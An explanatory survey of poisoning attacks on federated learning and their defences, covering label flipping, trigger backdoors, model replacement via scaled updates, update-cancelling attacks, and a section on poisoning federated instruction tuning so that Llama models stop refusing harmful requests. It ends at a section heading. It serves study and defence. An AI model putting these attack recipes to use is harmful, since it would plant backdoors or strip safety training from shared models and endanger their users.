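# Data poisoning and model poisoning in federated learning, and defence with private client validation sets

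## Federated learning and where an attacker can enter it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who own it. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own examples and sends back only the resulting change to the model. A coordinating server combines these changes into a shared model and sends it back to the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists three deployments: next-word prediction on Google's Gboard phone keyboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

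Because each client's data are private, nobody else can check them. A dishonest client can corrupt its training examples and then train as prescribed, which is data poisoning. Or it can skip the training and send any change to the model it likes, which is model poisoning. In one family of defences, other clients test the resulting models on their own labelled examples, which the attacker has never seen. How much protection this gives depends on who runs the tests, what they test for, and whether the attacker can falsify the results.

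### One training round

A round begins when the server picks n clients and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers, written θ. Client k trains the model on its own data for a few passes, which shifts the numbers to θₖ, and returns the update uₖ = θₖ − θ. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model:

θ′ = θ + η · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in one round. With η = 1, the new global model θ′ is the mean of the clients' models. Many systems also weight each update by the number of examples used to compute it, which the client reports and the server cannot verify. Training usually repeats this process for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

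Suppose a model is a single number, currently 0.50, and four clients train it to 0.54, 0.56, 0.52 and 0.58. Their updates are 0.04, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.08. The mean is 0.05, so the new model is 0.55. If the fourth client lies and sends −0.92 instead, the mean becomes −0.20 and the model drops to 0.30, which is further than any honest client moved it, and in the wrong direction. A plain average doesn't limit how far one client can move the model, and model-poisoning attackers exploit this by scaling their updates up.

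In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or similar devices. There can be a few thousand to billions of them, and the server selects a small fraction for each round. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals. There are at most about a hundred, and all of them take part in every round.

A middling case will serve as a running example: 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, with the server drawing 10 at random for each round. The average number of malicious clients in a round is 10 × 10/100 = 1. The chance that a round contains none is

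(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33

since the first draw must avoid 10 malicious clients among 100, the second 10 among 99, and so on. Over 100 rounds, then, the attacker sits out about 33, has one client in about 41, two in about 20, and three or more in about 6. Malicious clients fill half the places or more only about once in 1,500 rounds. A defence that always throws out the single worst-looking update will therefore throw out an honest one in a third of all rounds, and in a quarter of them it will leave at least one malicious update in.

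### What the server can check

Honest updates differ from one another, which makes it harder for a server to catch a bad update by looking for the one that differs from the rest. Much of machine-learning theory assumes that data are IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data are mostly non-IID. For example, one hospital may treat children and another cancer patients, and handwriting varies from person to person. As a result, the clients' updates pull in different directions, and a client with rare but genuine data can look much like an attacker. Researchers simulate this by splitting a public dataset unevenly among clients, often with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how alike the clients are (the smaller α, the more they differ).

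This is a problem for robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule, such as a median, that limits the influence of outliers. Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023) observe in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that most of these rules assume IID data and fail against current attacks when the data are non-IID. Some also reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, divided among 1,000 clients with non-IID data. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values of each model parameter before averaging, both reached 86.6% accuracy. The median reached 84.2%, and Krum, which keeps only the single update nearest its neighbours, reached 46.9%.

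An update can reveal something about the examples used to compute it, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If client A has the update 0.04, client B has 0.06 and their secret number is 7.31, A sends 7.35 and B sends −7.25. Neither message reveals its client's update on its own, but they sum to 0.10, the correct total. Because the server cannot see individual updates, it cannot take their median or trace a bad result to the client that caused it. It can still have somebody test the combined model.

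Developers test a model on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training so that the model cannot have memorised the answers. The share it gets right is an estimate of how it will do on new data. A firm that trains on its own data can set some aside, but a federated server often has none. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) grants that a trusted dataset at the server can help against model poisoning, but objects that it violates a basic design principle of federated learning, that the server stores no client data. The server could buy or collect examples elsewhere, though for hospital scans or private messages these may be scarce or unlike what the clients hold. Client validation instead uses the suitable examples that clients already have.

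### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

Much of the vocabulary for attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published in March 2025, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and directly covers poisoning in federated learning. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, open for comment until 18 December, which focuses on agentic systems, models that carry out tasks with tools.

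The crudest aim is to lower the model's overall accuracy. NIST calls this an availability attack, while federated-learning researchers mostly call it "untargeted". Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks usually detectable, because they cause a large drop in the standard performance measures. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less sure. If a model would have reached 85% accuracy and an attacker holds it to between 78% and 82%, the operator has nothing to compare it with and may well conclude that 82% is the best the data allow. Both points seem right, since they concern drops of different sizes.

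An attacker may instead want to break one class and leave the rest alone, for example by making a model that reads scans miss one kind of tumour. This has little effect on overall accuracy. If a model is 90% accurate on each of ten equally common classes and its accuracy on one class falls to 40%, its overall accuracy falls by only 5 points. With a hundred such classes, it would fall by half a point. Targeted attacks can be narrower still and affect only a single chosen input.

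The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer on inputs that contain a certain signal, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues describe face-recognition systems that researchers poisoned using ordinary sunglasses and earrings as triggers. In what Shejwalkar and colleagues call semantic backdoors, the trigger occurs naturally, such as a striped background behind a car, and any user with such a photograph sets off the backdoor without knowing it. Vassilev and colleagues' statement that a backdoor attacker must control the inputs at test time, to insert the trigger, as well as the training data therefore does not hold for semantic backdoors.

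A data-poisoning attacker controls only the training examples and sometimes their labels. This takes little access, since a phone's owner can type nonsense without breaking into any software. But the update still comes from the real training procedure, which limits what it can contain. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with x or with y, is always 0 or 1, whatever data the attacker feeds in. A model-poisoning attacker, who controls the client's software, can replace that gradient with any number and choose a new one every round.

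What an attacker knows depends partly on what they control. The server sends the global model to every client it selects, so a model poisoner knows the model under attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a data poisoner on a phone probably does not, because the model the phone uses is separate from the one it is training, and reading the second requires breaking into the device. Hospital staff who run the training software themselves would not have this obstacle. In almost any realistic case, the attacker cannot access the honest clients' data.

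It is prudent to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has adapted the attack to it. Shejwalkar and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule. An attacker may do almost as well without this knowledge. In the XFED attack of Mouri and colleagues, malicious clients get past eight defences without knowing which one is in use. Each client uses the sequence of global models it has received to work out how far to shift its update. A private validation set has some appeal because its contents can stay secret even when the design of the defence is public.

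### How large a malicious share is realistic

Earlier papers on untargeted poisoning typically gave the attacker between 20% and 50% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google Research, argued that such figures are unrealistic for deployed systems. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. A model poisoner could buy that many phones for over $6 billion, at roughly $25 each, and disable their protections. The attacker could also pay for access to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or compromise a popular app. They would then have to evade Android's security checks and employ engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that keeps changing. Anyone with that much access could make money from bank fraud or ransomware instead.

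Their own ceilings are 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These come from earlier surveys and discussions among practitioners, so they are informed judgement, and nobody has counted. They are also less tiny than they sound, since 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 phones. But random sampling then does a good deal of the defender's work:

| Federation | Malicious share | Clients per round | Average malicious per round | Rounds with none |
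|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (100 clients) | 10% | 10 | 1 | 33% |
| Phones, data poisoning | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Phones, model poisoning | 0.01% | 50 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| Phones, model poisoning, large rounds | 0.01% | 5,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Ten hospitals, one malicious | 10% | 10 (all) | 1 | 0% |

The chance that an attacker is selected depends heavily on the number of clients per round. The paper's cross-device experiments drew 25 to 50 clients per round, while the paper puts production rounds at up to 5,000. At that size, an attacker who controls 0.01% of clients appears in about two of every five rounds. One appearance can be enough against a plain average, because a single huge update outweighs all the others, and the paper acknowledges that larger rounds help the attacker in this case.

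Attacks at these shares reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point on all three datasets tested when the defence was robust aggregation or just a cap on the size of each update. The paper's results for undefended averaging are inconsistent. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the introduction reports that model poisoning at 0.01% cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, but the results section reports a loss of about 2 points. The paper therefore gives much stronger evidence that simple defences work than that undefended averaging is safe.

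All of this concerns overall accuracy. The same paper notes that simple label flipping (putting wrong labels on training examples) can plant a backdoor in a well-defended federation, although it barely affects overall accuracy even in an undefended one. It also cites an attack on plain averaging in which a single malicious client got one chosen example misclassified every time. A low share of malicious clients is therefore much less reassuring against backdoors. Most backdoors fade if the malicious clients do not take part regularly, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can make them last longer by placing them in the parameters that the model uses least.

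The percentages also do not apply to small federations. In a group of ten hospitals, the smallest possible malicious share is one hospital, or 10%, and it takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that model poisoning is impractical there because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their systems, and an intruder would have to stay inside for a long time at the risk of prosecution. This argument is reasonable for outside intruders but weaker for insiders, who do not have to break in. An insider could be a dishonest member, such as a bank that would profit if its competitors' credit model got worse, or one employee with access to the training machine. The paper's cross-silo experiments do not test this case, because all 50 organisations train honestly and only the data of some of their customers is poisoned.

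The other way for an attacker to get past the ceilings is to create fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator blocks these, and say that an operator who cannot should fix that before deploying federated learning. This is sensible advice, but anyone assessing a particular system has to check whether its operator followed it. Their paper cites a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. According to Mouri and colleagues, an attacker can run fake clients on emulators at fairly low cost and reach a share of about 20%, unless the operator's checks on new clients catch them.

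Recent work has not adopted the lower figures. Vassilev and colleagues write that model poisoning aimed at overall accuracy usually requires control of a large percentage of the clients. Mouri and colleagues put the usual requirement at around 20%, which is 200,000 devices in a federation of a million, and they agree that nobody could coordinate so many in practice. They propose instead malware that infects phones and makes each one poison its updates independently, so that there are no messages between phones for a firewall to detect. This makes the attack easier to run, but the attacker still has to infect 200,000 phones. The 10% in the running example is far too high for a phone keyboard, about right for ten hospitals with one dishonest member, and possibly too low for a service that lets anyone register.

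## Data poisoning through altered training examples

In data poisoning, the ordinary training procedure still computes the update, so the attacker has to supply examples that will lead it to produce a harmful one. The simplest method is to flip the labels of genuine examples.

### From a wrong label to a wrong model

Suppose that a model, given a photograph of a dog, assigns a probability of 0.70 to "dog", 0.20 to "cat" and 0.10 to everything else. Training compares these probabilities with the label. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, the gradient for the score of a class is

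g = p − y

where p is the probability that the model gives to the class, and y is 1 if the class is the label and 0 if it is not. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. With the label "dog", the gradient is 0.70 − 1 = −0.30 for "dog" and 0.20 for "cat", so the dog score goes up and the cat score goes down. If the attacker has changed the label to "cat", the gradient is 0.70 for "dog" and −0.80 for "cat". The dog score now goes down and the cat score goes up, and both move further than before because the error is larger.

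The model computes each score from features of the picture, such as the shape of the ears, multiplied by parameters. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) gives the gradient for each parameter as (p − y) times the strength of the feature. The wrong label therefore trains the model to treat a long snout as evidence of a cat. The client averages the gradients over a small batch of examples, takes a step, and moves to the next batch. The sum of its steps is its update. The server averages this update with those from the other clients, and every client selected for the next round starts from the result.

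### Why averaging weakens the attack

In the running example of 100 clients, let the 10 malicious ones relabel all their dogs as cats, and let every client hold the same number of dogs. Take a round with one malicious client among the ten selected. Its examples push the cat score up by 0.80 units, while each of the nine honest clients pushes it down by 0.20. The average push is

(0.80 − 9 × 0.20) / 10 = −0.10

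so the cat score still falls, only half as fast as it would have without the attack. A model poisoner in the same position could multiply its update by ten. The average would then be (8.00 − 1.80) / 10 = +0.62, and the attacker would win the round alone.

If a share q of the dog photographs are labelled "cat", the average gradient for the cat score is p − q, where p is the probability the model gives to "cat", and training settles where p = q. Here q is 10%, so the model gives "cat" a probability of about 10% and still classifies the photographs as dogs. To change the classification, the attacker needs about half the dog photographs to be labelled "cat". If all clients contribute equally, the attacker must hold about half the places in a round, which happens about once in 1,500 rounds. This calculation treats all dog photographs as alike. In practice, a dog that looks rather like a cat will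 be misclassified at a lower q.

An attacker can offset some of the dilution by using more data. If the server weights updates by number of examples, a client with 100 times as many examples as each of the others supplies 100/109, or 92%, of the average in a round of ten clients. Even without weighting, more examples mean more training steps and a larger update. Shejwalkar and colleagues exploited this by pooling the data of all the malicious clients, adding noisy copies and flipping the labels. They concluded that capping the size of each client's dataset is a highly effective defence against poisoning meant to reduce overall accuracy. The server can enforce such a cap only if it can check how much data a client used, or if it stops giving larger datasets more weight and limits the size of updates.

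Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that malicious clients can make training more unstable by sending arbitrary updates than by poisoning their data. Instability is how much a model's error on some example can change when one honest training example changes, and unstable training tends to give worse results on new data. With f malicious clients out of n, a strong robust aggregation rule and a convex loss (a simpler case than a neural network), poisoned data add instability in proportion to f/(n − f). Arbitrary updates can add at least √(f/(n − 2f)), constants aside. For 40 malicious clients out of 100, these terms are 0.67 and 1.41.

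The lower bound for arbitrary updates holds only when at least a third of the clients are malicious, so it does not cover the running example. It also relies on attackers who watch the other clients' messages and change their own during training, which someone who fixed a poisoned dataset in advance cannot do. In personalised federated learning, however, where clients get models fitted to their own data, an attacker can reproduce any false-gradient attack with false data, provided the system is guaranteed to learn accurately from enough honest examples. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved this in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*.

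### Experiments with label flipping

The early study of label flipping in federated learning is by Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They divided each dataset evenly and at random among 50 clients, drew 5 clients per round, and trained for 200 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled every example of one class as another. The main measure was recall, the share of examples of the attacked class that the finished model still recognises. For dogs relabelled as cats, the average losses over ten runs were:

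| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of recall on dogs (percentage points) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |

When 40% of clients were malicious, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The losses at 20% and 30% are larger than the simple calculation predicts, probably in part because each round uses only five clients. When 15 of the 50 clients are malicious, they make up at least three of the five in about 15% of rounds. If this happens near the end of training, too few rounds remain to undo the damage.

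In the timing experiments, when malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually finished about as well as one that nobody had attacked. When they took part only after round 75, recall swung sharply from round to round, and the final result depended mostly on which clients were in the last few rounds. Final recall on dogs was 57.5% if the last round included a malicious client and 73.1% if it did not. An attacker can raise its chance of selection by being available more often than honest clients. Gboard, for instance, trains only on phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi, and an attacker can leave phones plugged in all day. When at least 10% of clients were malicious and they had a raised chance of selection, recall could fall by more than 20 percentage points.

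Later work supports the finding about timing. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) tested eight kinds of model, from logistic regression to recurrent neural networks, and found that attacks were most damaging when they ran throughout training or in its later rounds. The server should therefore check the last rounds most closely and keep earlier models so that it can restore one if needed.

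Later work has mainly changed how to measure the attacker's strength. Tolpegin and colleagues gave every client the same mix of classes, so the share of clients that were malicious was also the share of dog images with wrong labels. Perifanis and Pavlidis separated these two shares in October 2026. They started from an image model that already recognised ten kinds of simple drawing with 97.5% accuracy, and had ten clients with non-IID data fine-tune its last layer for 50 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. The final model mistook 12.6% of circles for donuts with three malicious clients, but only 0.6% with five, the same as with no attack. The three happened to hold 64% of all the circles, and the five only 21%. These are single runs, but the pattern fits the calculation above, in which only the share of wrong labels within the class matters. A hospital that treats most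 patients with a rare disease could therefore make a shared model misclassify that disease, even if the hospital is a small part of the federation.

Non-IID data also weaken the defence that Tolpegin and colleagues proposed. They could tell malicious updates from honest ones using only the parameters that feed the attacked class's score. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a newer filter built on a similar idea works well only when the clients' data are alike.

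Theorists disagree on whether robust aggregation is the right response to wrong labels. Many of its guarantees concern "Byzantine" clients, which may send any update. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves that the best guarantees against such clients are also the best possible against poisoned data, which suggests that defending against the stronger attack does not weaken the defence against the milder one. But this result covers the worst case, and flipped labels are milder, because the difference between the predicted probability and the label, p − y, always lies between −1 and 1, which limits the harm a wrong label can do. Peng and colleagues assume a limit on how far poisoned gradients can deviate, and show that plain averaging then beats the leading robust rules if the clients' data differ enough. Robust rules can treat honest clients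 with unusual data as outliers, so the model learns less from them. Plain averaging may therefore be better for an operator who faces only wrong labels, but few operators can rule out stronger attacks.

### Planted triggers and correctly labelled poison

To plant a backdoor through data, an attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and labels them all with the class the trigger should produce. Nothing else links these examples to that label, so the model learns to rely on the trigger. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested this in the same federation. Malicious clients put a white pattern of 32 pixels in the corner of 20% of their drawings and relabelled those drawings as donuts. With three malicious clients, 6.8% of all training examples carried the pattern, and the final model classified 21.9% of drawings of other things as donuts when the pattern was added. With five malicious clients,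 that share rose to 31.3%. Accuracy on clean drawings fell by only about half a percentage point, so measuring it would not have revealed the attack.

The three malicious clients had more success with the backdoor than with label flipping, although they used about the same number of poisoned examples (843 drawings with the pattern and 888 relabelled circles). This is probably because the honest clients' correctly labelled circles counteracted the circles labelled as donuts, but none of their drawings contained the pattern. Honest clients still diluted the backdoor attack, and a single malicious client among the ten raised its success rate only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Training only the last layer also slowed the attack, since the earlier layers could not learn to detect the pattern. The success rates with three or more malicious clients were still rising when training stopped.

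Some attacks alter training examples without changing their labels. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) calls this clean-label poisoning and rates it harder to detect than false labels, which visibly clash with the data. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) describes how to make such an example. Suppose an attacker wants the model to mistake a particular photograph of a dog for a cat. They take a real photograph of a cat and alter its pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model's internal representation of it is as close as possible to that of the dog photograph. A human checker will correctly label the altered photograph "cat". Training on it then makes the model more likely to classify images with similar representations as cats, including the dog photograph.

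Altering training examples while keeping their labels correct is worth the effort only if somebody inspects the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect the data on phones, so an attacker there may as well flip labels. A bank or hospital that removes mislabelled records before training is a more natural target for this attack.

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a model that cars train together to recognise falsified safety messages. Each compromised car overwrote the most informative values in 10% of its genuine messages with extreme values typical of falsified ones, but kept the label "benign". The model learned to accept messages with those values. The attack succeeded more often as more cars were compromised, while accuracy on unaltered messages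 hardly changed. The labels are correct only in a formal sense, because a genuine message with falsified values is no longer genuine. The researchers also wrote the same extreme values into the falsified messages used to test the model, which is close to using a trigger, although the paper describes the attack as having none.

### Attacks on fine-tuned language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further, here on examples of instructions and good answers. Some of these examples teach the model to refuse harmful requests. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) presented the first data-poisoning attack on this safety training. Malicious clients follow the normal training procedure but train on harmful requests paired with answers that comply.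 They can take these pairs from public safety datasets, which include bad answers as examples of what to avoid, or generate them with another language model.

Ye and colleagues used Meta's Llama2-7B with ten clients, three of them malicious. Each client held 500 examples, and the server drew three clients in each of 100 rounds. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the attack on the newer Llama3.1-8B with the same numbers of clients, examples and rounds. Both groups put harmful requests to the final model, had an automatic classifier judge whether the answers were safe, and measured general helpfulness with MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten:

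| Experiment | Malicious clients | Safe answers, without and with attack | Helpfulness, without and with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, public attack data | 3 of 10 | 66%, 26% | 4.19, 4.14 |
| Ye and colleagues, generated attack data | 3 of 10 | 66%, 11% | 4.19, 4.19 |
| Tao and colleagues, public attack data | 2 of 10 | 76%, 21% | 2.72, 3.18 |
| Tao and colleagues, public attack data | 5 of 10 | 76%, 8% | 2.72, 3.34 |

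With two malicious clients out of ten, nearly half the rounds should have contained neither of them, yet safety still collapsed. Every malicious example was a harmful request, while the honest clients trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, in which such requests are presumably uncommon. The attackers may well have supplied most of the training on how to answer harmful requests, much like the three clients who held most of the circles. This is probably why averaging gave so little protection. A larger federation did not help when the malicious share stayed at 30%. With 100 clients, safe answers fell from 55% to 9%. Neither research group's main experiments went below a malicious share of 20%, so the results apply more to a small consortium than to a phone network.

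The best of the six robust aggregation rules that Ye and colleagues tried against the public attack data raised the share of safe answers only from 26% to 28%. They explain that honest and malicious clients both train the model to answer directly and in detail, so their updates look alike. Tao and colleagues found that a classifier trained in advance on labelled honest and malicious updates could tell them apart, and using it restored safety to 77% when three of ten clients were malicious. But the updates used to train it came from the same datasets as the attack, so the result does not show that it would recognise an unfamiliar attack.

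Image models that continue to learn after deployment can be poisoned without labels. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) studied clients that adapt a shared model to incoming pictures, for instance by making its predictions more confident, and then send their updates to the server. One malicious client adapts its own copy to altered pictures. It predicts the next global model from past ones and uses the prediction to choose pictures that will do harm after the server averages the updates. It also keeps the altered pictures' internal statistics close to those of normal pictures to avoid suspicion. The attack substantially reduced accuracy for the honest clients.

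### Clients who do not know that their data are poisoned

Data poisoning requires little of the attacker. Label flipping can be done without knowing the model or tampering with the client's software, and Tolpegin and colleagues note that non-experts can do it. Peng and colleagues give the example of a secure email system whose spam filter learns from its users. Hackers with ordinary accounts can mark spam as legitimate, and the filter will train on those false labels.

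An honest client can also train on poisoned data. A bank, for example, uses records that its customers helped to create, and a customer can falsify them. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments with 50 organisations, such poisoning had no effect on overall accuracy, even with plain averaging. The organisation's other records dilute the effect of the bad ones, and averaging with the other organisations' updates dilutes it further.

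Shared sources of data remove much of this protection. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations usually collect instruction data through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities, and that such data are hard to vet. If several clients download the same poisoned collection, the attacker reaches all of them without joining the federation, and contracts between the members do not prevent this. An honest client can try to clean its data, but a dishonest one would skip this step. Sagduyu and colleagues have each car look for "benign" messages that resemble falsified ones and relabel or remove them before training, which kept the attack's success low.

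Outside attackers can also poison the examples that a client keeps for validation. If a hospital sets aside a random fifth of its poisoned scans for validation, that fifth will, on average, contain the same proportion of false labels as the rest. The hospital would then honestly report results computed from corrupted data.

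## Model poisoning through altered updates

A model poisoner can send the server any update, including one produced by training on poisoned examples. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles et al., 2021) therefore treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. But a model poisoner can also multiply an update by a hundred, reverse its direction, or adjust it to pass whatever check the server is likely to run.

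Wang and colleagues add that nobody fully understands how much this extra freedom helps an attacker. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) measured this for backdoors in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, with each user as a client. The attacker wanted it to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name. With altered updates, 8 malicious clients were enough to make it do so half the time. With poisoned data alone, the attacker needed 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% of them (about 2,080) according to its results. These figures disagree, but even the smaller is 50 times the number needed with altered updates.

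### Replacing the global model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call their method model replacement. The attacker first trains a complete model, X, which does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. It then works out what to send so that the server's own averaging turns the global model into X. Setting θ′ equal to X in the server's averaging formula, θ′ = θ + η · (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n, and solving for the attacker's update, uₙ, gives

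uₙ = (n/η) · (X − θ) − (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁)

The attacker cannot see the honest updates in the last bracket, but late in training it does not need to. By then the global model has learned what the clients' data have in common. Each honest update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data, and these nearly cancel when the server adds them up. What remains is

uₙ ≈ (n/η) · (X − θ)

With ten clients and η = 1, the attacker sends ten times the difference between its own model and the global one. Suppose again that the model is a single number, currently 0.50, and that the attacker wants it to be 0.80. The difference is 0.30, so the attacker sends 3.00. If the nine honest updates add up to 0.02, the new model is

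0.50 + (3.00 + 0.02) / 10 = 0.802

Without scaling, the same update would have moved the model only to 0.532. The method is less exact early in training, because the honest updates still point in the same direction. If each honest update were 0.05, the new model would be 0.845. Two malicious clients in the same round can split the scaled update and send 1.50 each.

A server that moves only part of the way towards the average does not prevent this, because the attacker can scale up further. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, which like the running example had 100 clients and ten per round, the server moved a tenth of the way and the attacker used a scaling factor of 100. Keeping n and η secret does not help much. In the word-prediction task, the attack still worked well with factors below the exact value, and factors above it did not damage the model's ordinary accuracy.

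The CIFAR-10 attacker wanted the model to classify cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or were in front of a striped wall. One malicious client in one round immediately raised the success rate to almost 100%, with no effect on ordinary accuracy. The same client achieved nothing when it poisoned only its data. In the word-prediction task, a single update planted ten backdoors. Each worked at least 90% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

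Honest training then gradually erases the backdoor. The backdoor for green cars faded sooner than the one for striped walls, probably because other clients had pictures more like green cars. Backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly, while those planted near the end lasted, so the late rounds need the closest monitoring here too. Some systems also keep training after deployment, which gives the attacker new chances while the model is in use.

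*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than slower poisoning over many rounds, because it assumes a stronger attacker. The attacker has to control the client's software, and the server has to select that client late in training, which is a much smaller obstacle when the client is a hospital than when it is a phone.

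### Cancelling the honest clients' work

An attacker who only wants to lower accuracy does not need to train a model of its own. It can send the opposite of what the honest clients send. Take a round with eight honest and two malicious clients, and let h be the average honest update. The honest updates add up to 8h. If each malicious client sends −4h, the average is

(8h − 2 × 4h) / 10 = 0

The global model stays where it was, so the round is wasted. If h is 0.05, each malicious client sends −0.20. The factor needed to cancel the honest updates is the number of honest clients divided by the number of malicious ones, which is 4 here. A factor of 3 would leave a fifth of the normal progress, and a factor of 5 would move the model backwards at a fifth of its normal speed.

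Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FedReview* on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. They had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and drew ten per round. With plain averaging and no attack, the model reached 85.5% accuracy. A factor of 3 reduced accuracy to 62.3%, a factor of 4 to 18.4%, and a factor of 5 to 0.35%, which is no better than guessing.

To do this exactly, the attacker must know h. Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the honest updates, for instance because clients send them unencrypted. An attacker without that access can train honestly on its own clients' data and use the result as an estimate of h. The more the clients' data differ, the worse the estimate is.

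### Defences that compare updates

The crude versions of these attacks use very large updates, so the obvious remedy is to limit size. An update is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. Its norm, written ‖u‖, is the length of the arrow: the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a limit S:

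u → u · min(1, S/‖u‖)

In the replacement example, a limit of 0.10 cuts the update of 3.00 to 0.10. The attacker then moves the model by 0.01 instead of 0.30.

Clipping limits an update's length but not its direction, and the limit must be high enough to leave room for honest updates. When clients' data differ, their updates partly cancel in the average, so a single update can be much longer than the average. If eight of ten clients are honest, their updates may each have length 1 while the average of those updates, h, has length 0.25. The two malicious clients can then each send −4h, which also has length 1 and so passes a limit of 1 unchanged. Together they send −8h, which cancels the honest total of 8h.

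Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a combination of clipping and random noise on their word predictor, with 1,000 clients per round. Backdoors still worked for some sentences when 50 of those clients were malicious. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

Robust aggregation rules compare the updates with one another, and the median and the trimmed mean do this separately for each parameter. Suppose eight honest clients send updates of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 for one parameter, which average 0.05, and two malicious clients send −0.20 each. The plain average of all ten values is 0, the median is 0.045, and the trimmed mean, after dropping the two highest and the two lowest values, is 0.042. Both robust rules therefore preserve most of the honest clients' average update.

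Krum compares whole updates. If at most c of the n updates are malicious, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − c − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest score. With ten updates and c = 2, each score uses six neighbours. Multi-Krum picks several updates this way and averages them. Both can select an update that is close to the others overall but has one parameter far from theirs. To counter this, Bulyan picks several updates with Krum and then applies a form of trimmed mean to each parameter.

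These guarantees hold only up to a certain number of malicious clients. In a round of ten, Krum's proof allows three, because it requires c to be less than (n − 2)/2, and Bulyan's allows only one, because it requires c to be at most (n − 3)/4. The server must also choose c without knowing the true number. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten, it gets two on average, but three or more in about a third of rounds.

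All these rules require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Wang and colleagues report that a server can approximate a median from a small number of securely computed sums, but it is still unclear how to do this for more complicated rules.

Krum can even make a backdoor easier to plant. Late in training, honest updates scatter in all directions around the current global model, so a backdoored model that stays close to the global one is near the centre of the submitted models and Krum is likely to choose it. Krum then uses the chosen model as the new global model instead of averaging it with others, so the attacker doesn't need to scale it. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' test with 1,000 clients, a tiny fraction of malicious clients was enough to make this very likely. They accept that median aggregation protects against model replacement, but it lowered the word predictor's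 accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

### Attacks that stay within the rule

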